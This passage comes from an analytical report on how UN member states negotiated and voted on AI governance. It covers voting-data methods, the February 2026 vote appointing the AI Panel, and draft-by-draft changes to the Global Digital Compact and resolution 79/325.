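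Developing countries seldom divided along ideological lines. Costa Rica and Colombia refused the Dubai treaty and later signed the Cybercrime Convention. Brazil signed both, and India has signed neither. The Global Initiative counted ten Latin American signatories in Hanoi, from across the political spectrum. Many governments seem to have judged each text by what they could gain from it, such as payments for phone calls, a seat in a working group, or help with investigating online fraud. Basu (2026) notes in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that the last decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy has not won developing countries over wholesale, and he likewise expects them to deal with several powers at once on AI.

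This condition probably holds for AI, and perhaps more strongly, since few developing countries have a domestic AI industry to protect and many already put access first. In the twenty-year review, India singled out a planned AI fellowship for government officials as a potential "game-changer" for developing countries, while the US delegate called it more bureaucracy. Whichever side funds such programmes can expect a hearing for its other proposals, although in these episodes that did not give it control of anyone's vote.

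Engineers and companies had most influence over the internet itself. Governments trying to move the internet into the ITU would have needed network operators to carry out any treaty that changed how names and addresses work, and most of the big operators were in countries that refused to sign. Engineers and companies had much less power over cybercrime rules. Technology companies criticised the convention, but police can order a company with staff and servers in their country to hand over data, and the company will find it hard to refuse.

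AI lies somewhere between the two. A company can train and run a model without its rivals' agreement, so AI has no counterpart to the network operators whose consent any new internet rule needed. It also has no long-trusted body of engineers, like the one that set internet standards, to speak for the technology as a whole. Governments can regulate the companies in their own territory, so the power to block an international rule on AI lies less with engineers than with the few governments that host the leading developers, above all the United States and China.

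Information is the exception, because much of what is known about the most capable models is known only to the companies that build them. A company can decline to share it with the Panel unless its government requires disclosure.

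## What voting and sponsorship data show

Unlike the case histories, statistical studies of the General Assembly cover every recorded vote or every draft resolution submitted, and some go back to 1946. They can show which governments tend to side together and whether outside pressure affects them. There is less voting data on AI because the Assembly has adopted most of its texts on civilian AI without a vote.

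### From votes to positions

The simplest method is to count how often two states vote the same way. A common version, the S-score, codes a no as −1, an abstention as 0 and a yes as 1:

S = 1 − Σ(a − b)² / 4N

Here a and b are the two states' votes on a resolution, N is the number of resolutions on which both voted, and Σ is the sum over those resolutions. Two states that always agree score 1, and two that always oppose each other score 0. If one always abstains while the other always votes yes, they score 0.75.

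Two states that vote yes on nearly everything will get a high agreement score even if they disagree on the few texts that divide the Assembly. The score also changes with the agenda. If sponsors bring more texts about Israel one year, the United States will seem to move away from most other countries even though no government has changed its position.

Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, designed a model to deal with these problems. It gives each state a position, called an ideal point, on a single line, which they interpret as its attitude to the liberal order led by the United States. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, re-estimated a model of this kind with votes up to 2025. For one state, one year and one resolution, the formula is:

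Z = βθ + ε

The state's ideal point that year is θ. The resolution's discrimination, β, is how sharply it separates states along the line. Random noise, ε, comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Together, these three values determine Z, the state's inclination to support the text. Each resolution has two cutpoints. A state votes no if Z is below the lower one, abstains if Z is between them, and votes yes if Z is above the upper one.

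A hypothetical resolution has β = 1 and cutpoints at −0.5 and 0.5. State A has an ideal point of 2.2, roughly the American average since 2001 in Chupilkin's estimates, where the overall mean is 0. State A votes yes if 2.2 + ε is more than 0.5, which has a 96 per cent chance of happening.

| State | Ideal point | Yes | Abstain | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 96% | 4% | under 1% |
| B | 0 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
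| C | −1 | 7% | 24% | 69% |

If β were 0, the ideal point would drop out of the formula. All three states would then have the same chances, and nobody could learn anything about their positions from their votes.

Researchers observe only the votes, so they estimate the ideal points, β values and cutpoints that fit them best. The Assembly votes on some nearly identical resolutions year after year, and researchers hold β and the cutpoints constant for those. They therefore attribute any change in a state's vote on one of these resolutions to the state rather than to the agenda.

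S-scores and ideal points can give different answers. Chupilkin gave several AI models the texts of 5,555 resolutions and asked whether they would support each one. GPT-5 supported 97.3 per cent. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, GPT-5's closest match since 2001 was China by S-score, partly because China also votes yes often, but Russia by ideal point.

A one-dimensional scale describes AI politics only crudely, because a government that wants strict limits on AI and also resents American dominance has no obvious place on it. Bailey and Voeten (2018), in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting*, looked for a second dimension in Assembly votes generally.

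### Sponsorship

Governments can show support for a draft before any vote by sponsoring it. *Beyond roll-call voting* (Seabra and Mesquita, 2022) records who sponsored each of 2,518 Assembly drafts from 2009 to 2019, and at what stage they joined. The Assembly adopted 53 per cent of the drafts without a vote and voted on 29 per cent. Sponsors withdrew another 13 per cent, mostly amendments.

The average draft started with 55 sponsors and finished with about 67. Because a late signature on a popular text means little, Seabra and Mesquita gave more weight to states that signed early and alongside few others. Counting every signature equally split UN members into the familiar North and South, but the weighted data produced four groups. The largest had 85 members, mostly African, Caribbean and Pacific states. A Western group of 61 included nine South American countries. A third group of 38 came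 mainly from the Middle East and Africa but also included Cuba, Venezuela and Pakistan, and the remaining ten were Central Asian or former Soviet states. The G77 sponsored three-quarters of the drafts in the Second Committee, where AI now comes up, but its members' priorities are evidently less uniform than that share suggests.

Cordell and Dukalskis used the same data to study regime type. They report that sponsorship by non-democracies surged after 2016, and that these states aligned more closely with one another on drafts that Russia or China backed. They read this as a sign that attempts to re-engineer the UN may be gaining ground.

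This evidence is suggestive at best. The data end in 2019, before any of the UN resolutions on AI. Many countries became less democratic during the 2010s, so part of the rise may come from governments being reclassified rather than changing their behaviour. Co-sponsorship is also a weak commitment. Benin and Nigeria were listed as co-sponsors of Russia's 2012 text on traditional values and then abstained in the vote.

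### Criticism between friends

In the Universal Periodic Review, governments also make recommendations to the country under review, and that country declares which ones it accepts. Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, analysed 41,066 of these recommendations. States accepted 96 per cent of the mildest ones, such as a suggestion to share best practices, 84 per cent of recommendations for general engagement, and 56 per cent of recommendations to change behaviour.

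Governments criticized their friends more gently, but were more likely to accept criticism from them. Terman and Voeten identified friends partly by how close their ideal points were in UN voting. Among recommendations of similar subject and severity, a state was six percentage points more likely to accept one from a government that was one standard deviation closer to it on this measure. The difference was eight points for the most demanding recommendations. States were also about five points more likely to accept recommendations from their arms suppliers, while the results for aid donors were inconsistent.

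States do not always act on the recommendations they accept. Terman and Voeten cite a count by the monitoring group UPR Info, which found that states had fully or partly carried out 48 per cent of accepted recommendations two and a half years later, against 19 per cent of the rest. Some of that gap probably arises because governments accept what they already intend to do.

If the pattern holds for AI, a complaint about facial recognition would do more good coming from a government's partners than from its rivals. The Dialogue has no procedure for one state to make recommendations to another, so partners would have to raise it in the Human Rights Council or in private.

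### Aid and votes

Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006), in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, measured how often 143 countries voted with the United States between 1973 and 2002. Since Washington might reward friendly votes with aid, a correlation between the two would not show whether aid influenced votes. To isolate the part of American aid that did not depend on voting, they used aid from Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which are not thought to give aid in return for votes.

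Countries voted with the United States more often when they received more general budget support, which a government can spend largely as it likes, or more grants that did not oblige them to buy American goods. Loans made no clear difference. The estimated effects were more than twice as large on votes the State Department had labelled important. The study found no comparable pattern for the other G7 donors. In the published version, *Does US aid buy UN general assembly votes?*, Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2008) attribute the effect to budget support and to grants in general.

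The 2006 paper also reports that aid from the four smaller donors did not significantly predict American aid in the main test, which weakens the method. A different technique, using data from earlier years, gave the same result.

Seabra and Mesquita found that when the United States had already sponsored a draft, its NATO allies and countries dependent on its aid or trade were more likely than others to sponsor it too. They found weaker evidence of a similar pattern for China.

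A developing country's vote on an AI text may therefore reflect its ties to the sponsor more than its views on AI. This kind of American influence has probably shrunk since the 2025 aid cuts, but these studies are too old to confirm it.

### How UN bodies have decided on AI

The table lists the main UN decisions on AI since 2024.

| Date | Text | Body | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
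| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Assembly | No vote | | |
| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311, on capacity-building | Assembly | No vote | | |
| September 2024 | Global Digital Compact | Assembly | No vote | | |
| December 2024 | Resolution 79/62, on autonomous weapons | Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2024 | Resolution 79/239, on AI in the military domain | Assembly | 159 | 2 | 5 |
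| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating the Panel and the Dialogue | Assembly | No vote | | |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the Panel's members | Assembly | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| October 2026 | Resolution 63/15, on AI and human rights | Human Rights Council | No vote | | |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on AI governance | Second Committee | 79 | 57 | 47 |

The United States led the first of these texts and China led the second, and neither forced a vote on the other's text. Russia voted against both military resolutions. Support for texts on autonomous weapons remains broad. In another Assembly vote on the subject, 163 states were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

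The Russian draft was the only civilian text on the list to split the membership. EconoTimes reported that it would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. The full Assembly still has to vote on it. The 79 states in favour were 58 per cent of those voting yes or no, but only 41 per cent of the UN's 193 members. The EU probably objected to the draft for reasons other than the Panel, since it had supported the appointment of the Panel's members nine months earlier.

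### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly met that afternoon to appoint the 40 experts the Secretary-General had recommended. It first appointed two people, one of them American, to a UN oversight unit without a vote. The United States then asked for a recorded vote on the Panel.

The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, raised a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. She called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that she also complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members, two of whom are American. The same US administration was in office the previous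 August, when the Assembly created both bodies without a vote, as the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) records.

Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, recalled the bloc's long-standing call for international frameworks that give developing countries a fair part in governing AI. The delegate also mentioned the benefits for public services, education and health, and regretted that anyone had called a vote "on such an important matter". The Assembly then approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

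Ukraine said it supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate alleged that he had close links to Russian state institutions, including a management role at a large state-owned bank, and that these could create a conflict of interest.

Cyprus spoke for the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine. It called on members to uphold the Panel's scientific excellence and independence, which it said would be essential to the Panel's legitimacy. The British delegate asked them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. All of these governments except Ukraine voted yes, but the Europeans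 were mainly concerned with the Panel's working methods and China with its agenda.

The tally supports quite different descriptions of the result.

| Figure | Calculation | What someone could argue from it |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 117 of the 119 yes and no votes | Governments back the Panel almost unanimously, and the United States is isolated |
| 61% | 117 of the 193 members | A clear majority backs it, but nearly two in five governments did not say so |
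| 37% | 72 of the 193 members are not in the tally | Many governments were indifferent or avoided taking sides |

The 98 per cent figure follows the Assembly's rules, which count only yes and no votes when deciding whether a proposal has passed. It is also the best measure of active opposition, which was tiny, but a poor measure of enthusiasm. The G77 has 134 members, so at least 17 of them did not vote yes, and the true number must be much higher because many of the 117 yes votes came from European or other rich countries. Paraguay and Tunisia also belong to the G77, although Uruguay, speaking for the whole bloc, had just expressed regret about the vote.

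The 72 missing states are harder to interpret, and should not be counted as either opponents or silent supporters. Some governments stay away on purpose, to avoid offending either side. Others have too few diplomats to cover every meeting, or have lost their vote by falling two years behind with their contributions to the UN. At the same meeting the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Togo had paid enough to avoid that penalty. Far fewer states missed the November vote on Russia's draft, in which 183 took part, but committee votes in the autumn come when most delegations are fully staffed, and a single appointment in February is easier to miss.

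An S-score places Ukraine's abstention exactly halfway between the American no and the Chinese yes. Ukraine therefore scores 0.75 with each country on this vote, though its stated objection was to one person out of 40. An ideal-point model that treats abstention as a midpoint has the same problem. Goplerud's *A Unified Framework for Ideal Point Estimation* describes a method that can also treat abstention as a separate kind of choice, but no method can recover the reason for an abstention. The vote also provides almost no information about differences among the 117 states that voted yes.

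None of the percentages is weighted by states' power, and the American vote against the Panel may matter more to its prospects than dozens of votes in favour.

### What the figures leave out

The largest gap in voting data is resolutions adopted by consensus, without a vote. According to Seabra and Mesquita, states are about three times as likely to vote on a disarmament resolution as on a development one. Voting records therefore contain a lot about nuclear weapons and relatively little about subjects on which developing countries cooperate. IGCC's *At the United Nations, the United States May Not Be as Isolated* argues that the data give too much weight to issues on which the United States is in the minority. A researcher who used only the votes in the table would miss the resolutions that contain most of what governments have agreed on civilian AI.

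Votes also depend on matters outside the text. In October 2026 the United States cast the only vote in the UN First Committee against a resolution on the illegal trade in small arms, which 178 states supported, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). The committee had adopted that resolution by consensus every year from 2022 to 2025. American opposition to the AI Panel looks like part of a wider change in how the United States votes at the UN, and a later administration could reverse it for reasons unrelated to AI.

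Some votes also need correcting afterwards, as those of Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia did in 2025. Heraty and Kilby note in *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN* that states have been able to correct their votes since the mid-1950s and that the meeting record lists the corrections. Anyone who uses a roll call to classify a particular government should therefore check the meeting record.

Voting and sponsorship data record very little of the bargaining over wording. Seabra and Mesquita's 2,518 drafts went through 1,070 revisions and additions, and their data show when each sponsor joined. The data do not show which phrase a government demanded in return for its signature, or which paragraph the sponsors gave up to avoid a vote. Two resolutions that pass without a vote look the same in the data, even if negotiators removed everything contentious from one and nothing from the other.

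## Draft texts compared: the Global Digital Compact and the resolution creating the AI panel

The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325, which created the Panel and the Dialogue, without a vote. There are no roll calls to study, but there are several drafts of each text. Two ambassadors, known as co-facilitators, led each negotiation. They listened to delegations, revised the text and circulated a new version.

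Comparing drafts shows what changed and when, but it is a poor guide to who wanted the change. The co-facilitators of the AI resolution wrote in a June 2025 letter (United Nations, 2025) that they had based their latest version on edits proposed by governments and on "bridging proposals" meant to settle disagreements. A new phrase could therefore be one delegation's demand or the co-facilitators' guess at what everyone would tolerate. Drafts also leave out oral deals, such as a promise to accept one paragraph if another delegation stops objecting to a second, or a favour on an unrelated resolution. Speeches and lobbyists' letters fill some of these gaps, though speakers and lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate.

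### The Compact, April to September 2024

The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the talks on the Compact and published a first draft on 1 April 2024. Its objective on AI was to govern emerging technologies, including AI, for humanity. In the version governments adopted on 22 September, the objective was to "enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity". The heading no longer included other emerging technologies, and "enhance" is a weaker commitment than "govern".

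Governments agreed to create the Panel and the Dialogue but left almost everything else about them, including who would choose the experts, to a second negotiation. They did not create the global AI fund that the Secretary-General's advisory body wanted, and instead asked him to propose options for voluntary financing. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), an American research institute, had complained that August of "surprisingly little public discussion" of how governments and scientists could reach agreement on AI's risks.

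The heading on human rights became stronger between the first draft and the adopted text. The first draft had the objective of an inclusive, open, safe and secure digital space, and the adopted text adds that this space "respects, protects and promotes human rights". Governments also promised to refrain from internet shutdowns. In 2023 António Guterres had proposed a mechanism, run with the High Commissioner for Human Rights, to advise on rights in the digital space, but the Compact only acknowledges the High Commissioner's efforts to give such advice on request, within existing and voluntary resources.

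On internet governance, the changes mostly favoured the existing arrangements. Guterres had also proposed an annual Digital Cooperation Forum, which many engineers saw as a rival to the Internet Governance Forum. ICANN and other technical bodies objected that his proposals treated them as part of civil society. The adopted Compact creates no such forum, calls the Internet Governance Forum the primary multistakeholder platform, and lists the technical community separately. It also repeats the 2005 promise of "enhanced cooperation", a phrase favoured by governments that want a larger role for states.

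### Russia's amendment to the Pact for the Future

The Compact was an annex to the Pact for the Future, so anything that delayed the Pact would have delayed both. When the Assembly met to adopt them on 22 September 2024, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Vershinin, proposed an amendment saying that the UN should not intervene in matters essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria backed it.

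The UN Charter already contains nearly the same rule, which made the amendment awkward to oppose on its merits. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African Group, avoided this problem by moving that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, so delegates had to decide only whether to consider it. They approved the motion by 143 votes to seven, with 15 abstentions, and adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote. Russia distanced itself from the consensus.

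Many of the 143 governments share Russia's view of sovereignty, but they had spent months on a package in which every group had given something up, and a last-minute amendment could have reopened all of it. The motion also came from Africa, so Russia could not easily present the result as a Western manoeuvre against developing countries.

### Eight months on the AI resolution

The second negotiation began in January 2025 under Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain. On 28 February they published an outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), and on 19 March a "zero draft", the UN's term for a first full text. Governments went through the zero draft five times in six weeks, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025). Revision 1 followed on 15 May, revision 2 on 4 June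 and revision 3 on 24 June.

On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated revision 4 as the "final draft" and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. At least one government presumably objected, since a fifth revision followed. The file containing it is dated 1 August and accompanies the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025). The President submitted the draft resolution on 18 August, and the Assembly adopted it on 26 August.

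In the table, the last column covers everything that changed after revision 4, whether in revision 5 or in the text the President submitted.

| Issue | Zero draft | Revisions 1 to 4 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | The Secretary-General appoints an Expert Committee of 20; the Assembly elects an Advisory Committee of 40 | Rev. 1: a separate committee of 20 appoints a single panel of 40. Rev. 2 to 4: the Secretary-General recommends 40 names and the Assembly appoints them | As in revisions 2 to 4 |
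| Government nominations | One of several sources of candidates for the Expert Committee | Rev. 1: governments nominate half of the appointment committee. Rev. 2 and 3: "due consideration" for governments' and other nominations. Rev. 4: not mentioned | "Due consideration" for governments' nominations only |
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure compulsory, at nomination | Rev. 2: disclosure encouraged, at nomination and afterwards. Rev. 3 and 4: required at both stages | Required at both stages |
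| Nationality and affiliation | No limit per country; Advisory Committee seats shared equally among regions | Rev. 2: no limit. Rev. 3: two members per nationality. Rev. 4: two per affiliation instead | Two per nationality and two per affiliation |
| Military uses | Not mentioned | Rev. 2: the Compact described as non-military. Rev. 3: the resolution focuses on non-military AI. Rev. 4: the bodies' activities limited to it too | As in revision 4 |
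| Open models | Not mentioned | Rev. 3: added to the Dialogue's topics | Kept |
| Political outcome | A summary by the co-chairs | Rev. 1: a declaration. Rev. 2: a chapter in the Compact's review. Rev. 3: a resolution. Rev. 4: a negotiated declaration | "Common understandings" |
| Future of the two bodies | They "shall be reviewed" | Rev. 2: the same. Rev. 3 and 4: their continuation "may be considered" | As in revisions 3 and 4 |

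### Who chooses the experts

Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General's 20 experts would have controlled the reports, while the 40 people elected by the Assembly would only have "contributed" to them. Each of the UN's five regional groups would have had eight of the 40 elected seats, so developing regions would have had most of them.

In ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), seven rights groups and three individual researchers objected that nobody had defined the Advisory Committee's contribution, so its members might water down the experts' findings. They also wanted safeguards against "corporate capture and/or state dominance".

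The G77, the largest bloc, disliked the proposal for nearly the opposite reason. In February Iraq had described the group's preferred model in the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025). Under this model, government representatives would sit in a plenary, governments would elect the Panel's leadership, and independent scientists would do the work beneath them. In March the G77 "strongly" rejected any selection committee.

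Revision 1 gave each side part of what it wanted. *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), published by CADE, a project that works with civil society on digital policy, describes a single panel of 40 members and an Independent Appointment Committee to choose them. A new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly, would have elected half of the committee from governments' nominees, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the rest. The Plenary would also have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and provide input. Of all the drafts, this one came closest to the G77's plenary, but it also included the kind of committee that the G77 had rejected.

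In revision 2 the co-facilitators removed both the committee and the Plenary. The Secretary-General gained the most from this change and would now recommend all 40 names. Governments kept the formal power to appoint, but revision 2 called the names a "closed list", which implies that the Assembly could not swap one candidate for another. Revision 3 dropped the word "closed", but the Assembly still voted on all 40 names together in February 2026.

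Governments also lost a standing body through which to guide the Panel. Revision 2 would have given the UN General Assembly one "interactive dialogue" with the Panel a year. Revision 3 raised the maximum to two, and the final text kept that limit. Delegates can criticise the Panel in these sessions, but the resolution does not oblige the Panel's members to follow their advice.

The rule on nominations changed more often. Revisions 2 and 3 required the Secretary-General to give due consideration to nominations from governments and to "other nominations". Revision 4 replaced this with a requirement to take account of candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. The final text keeps the new requirement and restores due consideration for governments' nominations, but not for other nominations. Governments therefore ended up slightly better off than in revision 2.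 Anyone could still apply through the open call, but only governments' nominees are entitled to due consideration.

The strength of the claim is unclear because "due consideration" sets no quota and the Secretary-General need not explain a refusal. But a government whose candidate he passed over can cite the phrase in a complaint.

### Limits on members

Revision 3 allowed at most two members per nationality, so a panel of 40 would have had to include at least 20 nationalities. This mainly disadvantaged the United States and China, which could otherwise have expected several seats on merit. Revision 4 replaced it with a limit of two members per affiliation, which would have prevented any company or university from holding more than two seats but allowed a country with several leading employers to hold more. The final text has both limits.

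The nationality limit doesn't determine how much influence American companies have, because it applies to members' nationalities, not their employers'. Three American companies could each employ a panel member from a different country without breaking either limit.

The rule on disclosing conflicts of interest was first compulsory, then optional, then compulsory again. Under the zero draft, candidates "shall provide" full disclosure, but only when nominated. The joint letter called for disclosure throughout members' terms. Revision 2 covered both nomination and members' terms but only "encouraged" disclosure. Revision 3 and later texts required it at both stages.

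The disclosure rule in Revision 2 covered "all actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The later texts dropped those adjectives and cover "all conflicts of interest", which a member could interpret as excluding shares in a company that the Panel has not yet discussed. The resolution also does not specify who checks the disclosures, whether the public can read them, or what happens to a member with a serious conflict.

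### What the Panel may study

The February outline gave the Panel several tasks that would have interested people worried about catastrophic risk. The Panel was to scan the horizon, offer "early warnings" about fast-moving technologies, and assess AI's "capabilities" as well as its opportunities, risks and impacts. The zero draft kept "capabilities" but dropped the early warnings. By revision 1, according to CADE's summary, the Panel was to assess only opportunities, risks and impacts, as in the final text.

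The Panel can still describe what models can do, since it could hardly assess the risk of cyberattacks otherwise. But a member who wants a chapter on capabilities can no longer point to an explicit instruction when colleagues would rather use the space for something else.

The co-facilitators also narrowed the Panel's research role. Their outline would have allowed it to start research on gaps in AI capacity, and the G77 wanted it to be able to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly for developing countries. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), however, asked for a clear statement that the Panel does no new research, and the CCIA (2025), which represents computer and internet companies, proposed adding "building on existing research". The final text confines the Panel to synthesising and analysing existing research.

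This looks like a victory for business, but there are other possible explanations. The Compact had already called for the Panel to draw on existing initiatives and research networks, so the wording was close to agreed language, and nobody had offered money to commission studies. Whatever the reason, developing countries lost most, because there is less research on AI in poor countries than in rich ones, and a panel that only reviews existing studies will have less to say about them.

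The provisions for money and staff also weakened between drafts. The zero draft asked the Secretary-General to set up a secretariat using his digital technology office, the ITU and UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency). In revision 2 this became "appropriate Secretariat support" within existing resources, with no bodies named. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the G77, gives a political reason in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). He recalls that UN agencies were competing for responsibilities as donations shrank, and lobbying governments to favour them. Governments did not want to put the digital technology office in charge, so they chose a working group of all the UN agencies with an interest in AI. As a result, no single agency controls the Panel's support or has a strong reason to find money for it.

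### Human rights, military uses and open models

The joint letter criticized the zero draft for mentioning human rights only once, in the paragraph on the Dialogue. It asked for links to the human rights bodies in Geneva, a defined role for the High Commissioner, and a basis in international human rights law for both mandates. The final resolution includes none of these and still mentions human rights only once, as one of the Dialogue's seven topics.

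By CADE's account, the wording around that topic changed between revisions 1 and 2. Revision 1 gave the Dialogue tasks, such as discussing measures to protect human rights, promoting human oversight of AI and strengthening safe and trustworthy systems. From revision 2 on, these were subjects for discussion. The change makes it much harder for the Dialogue to fail, because it only has to discuss human oversight rather than promote it.

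The military exclusion widened with each revision. Revision 2 only noted that the Compact's commitments applied in the non-military domain. Revision 3 excluded military uses from the resolution itself. Revision 4 and the final text also limited the "activities" of the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, so the experts could not take up military AI on their own initiative.

Governments with large military AI programmes gained most from this. Global Partners Digital, a London-based rights group, objected in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the exclusion could leave out systems with both civilian and military uses. A cautious secretariat could read the exclusion that way. A less restrictive reading is that the Panel may assess a general-purpose model, including its ability to find software flaws, as long as it does not discuss how armies use the model. The resolution supports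 either reading, and the Panel will have to choose one.

In revision 3, the co-facilitators added "open-source software, open data, and open AI models" to the Dialogue's topics. An open model is one that others can download and run, which helps governments and firms that cannot afford to build their own. The Compact's passage on digital public goods contains almost the same list, so delegates who had accepted it there had little basis for rejecting it in the resolution.

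The addition required little compromise from anyone. Companies that sell access to closed models may not welcome it, and some safety researchers worry that nobody can recall an open model once criminals have it, but the topic is worded neutrally enough for both to raise their concerns. Revision 3 also expanded "capacity gaps", previously two words on the list, into a passage on access to AI applications, computing power and skills in developing countries, which was a clearer gain for the G77.

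### Paragraph 8

Governments argued longest over what, if anything, the Dialogue should produce. The zero draft provided only for a summary by the co-chairs. From revision 2 onwards, paragraph 8 dealt solely with this question, and the proposed outcome changed in every version.

Under revision 1, the co-chairs would have consulted governments on a declaration on AI governance whenever the Dialogue met in New York, and the General Assembly would have adopted the declaration. Because the Dialogue was to move between cities, this could have led to a series of declarations. No draft offered more to governments that wanted the UN to set norms on AI.

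Revision 2 replaced the declaration with a "substantive chapter" on AI in the review of the Compact. AI became one of many subjects in the text, so delegates could trade concessions on it for concessions on data governance or money for internet access. This helped governments wary of UN rules, while those that wanted rules lost a separate document and the chance to negotiate another.

Under revision 3, the President of the Assembly would appoint co-facilitators for consultations on a resolution on AI governance, "to be adopted" before the review. This was at least as strong as revision 1, because a resolution has a fixed form, a place on the agenda and, if consensus fails, can be put to a vote that the G77 could win. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the idea was contentious.

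Revision 4 brought back a declaration, this time through "intergovernmental negotiations" led by the co-facilitators of the Compact's review. The declaration would have reflected "common understandings", and companies and campaign groups could have endorsed it. But it would only have been an input to the review, and the paragraph no longer said that the Assembly would adopt it.

The final text keeps only the "common understandings", which governments are to settle in consultations led by the co-chairs of the second Dialogue. "Consultations" sounds less demanding than "negotiations", and the text does not require a document. Companies and campaign groups cannot endorse the result, and the co-chairs only have to take their contributions into account.

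The weaker text mostly hurt the governments that had wanted a clear outcome. The G77 had asked in March for the Dialogue to produce policy recommendations, shared governance frameworks or other key outcomes. ICC had welcomed non-binding outcomes because they would keep the Dialogue from being "drawn into negotiations over wording of text". The rights groups had opposed outcomes that governments alone negotiate, so they had reason to be glad that the text became weaker, but it is still up to governments to agree on whatever remains.

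The change matters less than the length of the argument suggests, because the Assembly can pass resolutions on AI without authorization from paragraph 8. Russia's draft went through the Second Committee in November 2026 without it. But in August 2025 governments gave up a guaranteed process with its own leaders and a deadline. The surviving wording also makes strong conclusions harder to reach, since a government that dislikes a proposed red line can say there is no common understanding on it.

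### The review and renewal clause

Under paragraph 12 of the UN General Assembly's final text, the continuation of both bodies' terms of reference "may be considered and decided upon" when the Assembly reviews the Compact at its 82nd session. That session opens in September 2027 and lasts a year.

The zero draft and revision 2 had the Assembly decide that both bodies "shall be reviewed". The later wording, "may", makes the decision optional. This is probably a compromise, since the G77 had argued in March that neither body needed a high-level review, though this can't be confirmed from the drafts. The subject also changed from a review, which can end with praise and a few suggestions, to a decision on the "continuation" of the terms of reference, which implies that they might not continue.

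The resolution sets no end date for either body and does not specify what happens if the Assembly decides nothing. Supporters can argue that the Panel and the Dialogue continue, because the Assembly created them without a time limit and the Dialogue is to meet annually. Opponents can reply that a clause about continuation would be unnecessary if continuation were automatic. The supporters' reading seems stronger, since "may" places no duty on the Assembly. The first Panel members' three-year terms also run until early 2029, well after the session opens.

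The Assembly can change or abolish a body it created whenever a majority wants to, so in practice the clause mainly gives critics an occasion to seek changes. In 2027 anyone will be able to raise the subject without explaining why. A government could, for instance, offer to support renewal in exchange for a narrower mandate or a new plenary of states. By then the Panel will have published reports, and it will be preparing others while governments discuss its future.

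### Four accounts of who wanted what

| | Choosing the experts | The Dialogue | Main fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oweke and the G77 | More say for governments, especially over nominations | A separate track for governments, and policy recommendations | Developing countries left out of decisions |
| Global Partners Digital | A broader role for non-state groups | Open debate, without outcomes negotiated only by states | State control |
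| ARTICLE 19 and others | Safeguards against both governments and companies | Direct contact between those who build AI and those it affects | Political interference and repression |
| ICC and CCIA | Scientists from companies among the members | Exchange of good practice, with no separate track for governments | Duplicated work and talks over wording |

According to Oweke, developing countries argued for a "tenuous link" through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, while the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Everyone agreed that the Panel should be protected from big technology companies. Governments could not settle the question of their own influence, so they adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency" and left the Panel to write its own procedures.

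His account is valuable because he took part in the negotiations, but "tenuous" does not describe the G77's opening position, in which governments would have elected the Panel's leaders and sat in a plenary above it. The bloc may have reduced its demands by the summer, or the request may have come to seem modest to him after he had made many concessions. He also describes his opponents' motives, and no European or American negotiator has given a comparably detailed account. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) describes a consensus showing "broad support".

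Global Partners Digital followed the same talks but had a different concern. It praised revision 1 for its appointment committee and fully multistakeholder Dialogue. It called revision 2 a "clear regression" because the way of choosing experts was more "state-centric" and everyone outside government got a single plenary segment. It also reported that the G77 and China could not support the draft either, because they wanted a larger role for states. Both complaints were about the same text, in which the Secretary-General picks the names and the Assembly approves them. A campaign group can see that process as state control, while a government can see it as a lack of control.

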